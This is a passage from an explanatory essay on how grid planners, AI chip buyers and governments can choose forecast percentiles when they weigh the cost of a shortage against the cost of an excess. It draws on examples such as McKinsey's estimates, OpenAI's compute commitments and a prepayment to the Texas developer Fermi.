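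**A grid planner** has to weigh the risk of blackouts against the cost of idle plants and power lines. McKinsey considers building too little the greater risk in the near term, because a power plant that data centers don't need can replace retiring coal plants. Other customers pay even less for an excess if contracts make data centers pay for power they reserved but didn't use. If a shortage costs three times as much as an excess, the planner should build for the 75th percentile of forecast demand. If contracts cover half the cost of the excess, the ratio becomes six to one, and the planner should build for the 86th percentile.

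The harm from a shortfall depends on who goes without power. If the utility can make new data centers wait, or switch them off during a heat wave, a shortfall delays computing instead of cutting power to homes. McKinsey notes that data centers have shown little willingness to cut their use, because computing is worth far more to them than the electricity costs. But a planner who can require these cuts as a condition of connecting could reasonably plan for a lower percentile.

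The probabilities also have to describe demand in the planner's own area, which strict terms can change quickly. AEP Ohio's queue shrank to 13 gigawatts under its new terms, and McKinsey now puts it at 5.64 gigawatts.

**A chip buyer** loses customers if it has too little compute. OpenAI told investors that compute had become "a product constraint", and described Anthropic's caution about buying it as a failure to foresee demand. Kim found that Claude often went down in the spring because too many people were using it. If $10 of compute brings in $50 from customers, as Patel says it sometimes has for Anthropic, each $10 unit the buyer lacks loses it $40 of profit, and each idle unit wastes $10. The buyer should then plan for the 80th percentile of its own need. If it can rent out idle chips for half their cost, it should plan for the 89th.

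The formula assumes that every excess chip costs the buyer the same amount, an assumption that fails when a large excess could bankrupt the buyer. A slump would leave many companies with idle chips at once, so the rental price would fall just when the buyer most needed the income. OpenAI has about $750 billion of compute commitments and $50 billion of annualized revenue, so it has more reason for caution than its profit on each chip suggests. A buyer also shouldn't order more chips than it will have powered buildings for, even if customers want more.

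A government preparing for dangerous capabilities has to plan for a date instead of a quantity. If being unprepared for a year is nine times as bad as preparing a year too early, the government should be ready by the date on which the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived. For example, if it thinks an AI that can help carry out major cyberattacks has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029, it should be ready by the end of 2027, even though the AI will probably arrive later.

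For this purpose, the upper end of a compute forecast matters more than the mean. The government should also be careful about relying on shortages to provide extra time, because slower compute growth delays the nearest milestones least.

A government that could slow AI down should use the conditional forecast when deciding whether to do so. An unconditional forecast includes the chance that the government will act. If officials expect the capability to come late because they will probably intervene, and then decide not to intervene because it is coming late, they have relied on a slowdown that won't happen.

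### The case against planning for extremes

The Washington nuclear default shows the danger of planning for the worst case, even when a shortfall would do great harm. If a shortfall does 19 times as much harm as an excess, the formula gives the 95th percentile, not the highest number anyone has forecast. The far end of a distribution is also the least reliable part, because it depends most on assumptions we can't test against past data.

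Local plans for high demand can also add up to far more capacity than the country is likely to need. Suppose ten utilities of equal size each build for the 90th percentile of their own demand. If demand in the ten areas is independent and normally distributed, the chance that the country will need as much as they build in total is about 1 in 40,000. A nationwide AI boom would make that chance much higher, but developers that apply to several utilities for a single project would lower it. A planner responsible for the whole grid should therefore choose a percentile for total demand instead of adding up high local estimates.

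A company can often prepare for a high outcome without paying for all of it now. ServerNews reports that a large cloud company agreed to pay the Texas developer Fermi $200 million in advance for a 600-megawatt project, partly to bring electricity to the site, before signing a lease. At about $30 billion per gigawatt including chips, that is roughly 1% of the project's full cost. Because reserving too much at this stage costs little, a company can reserve land and power for the 90th percentile of its need and order chips and buildings for a lower percentile. It can then raise or cancel the later orders when it sees how much capacity opened in the previous year.
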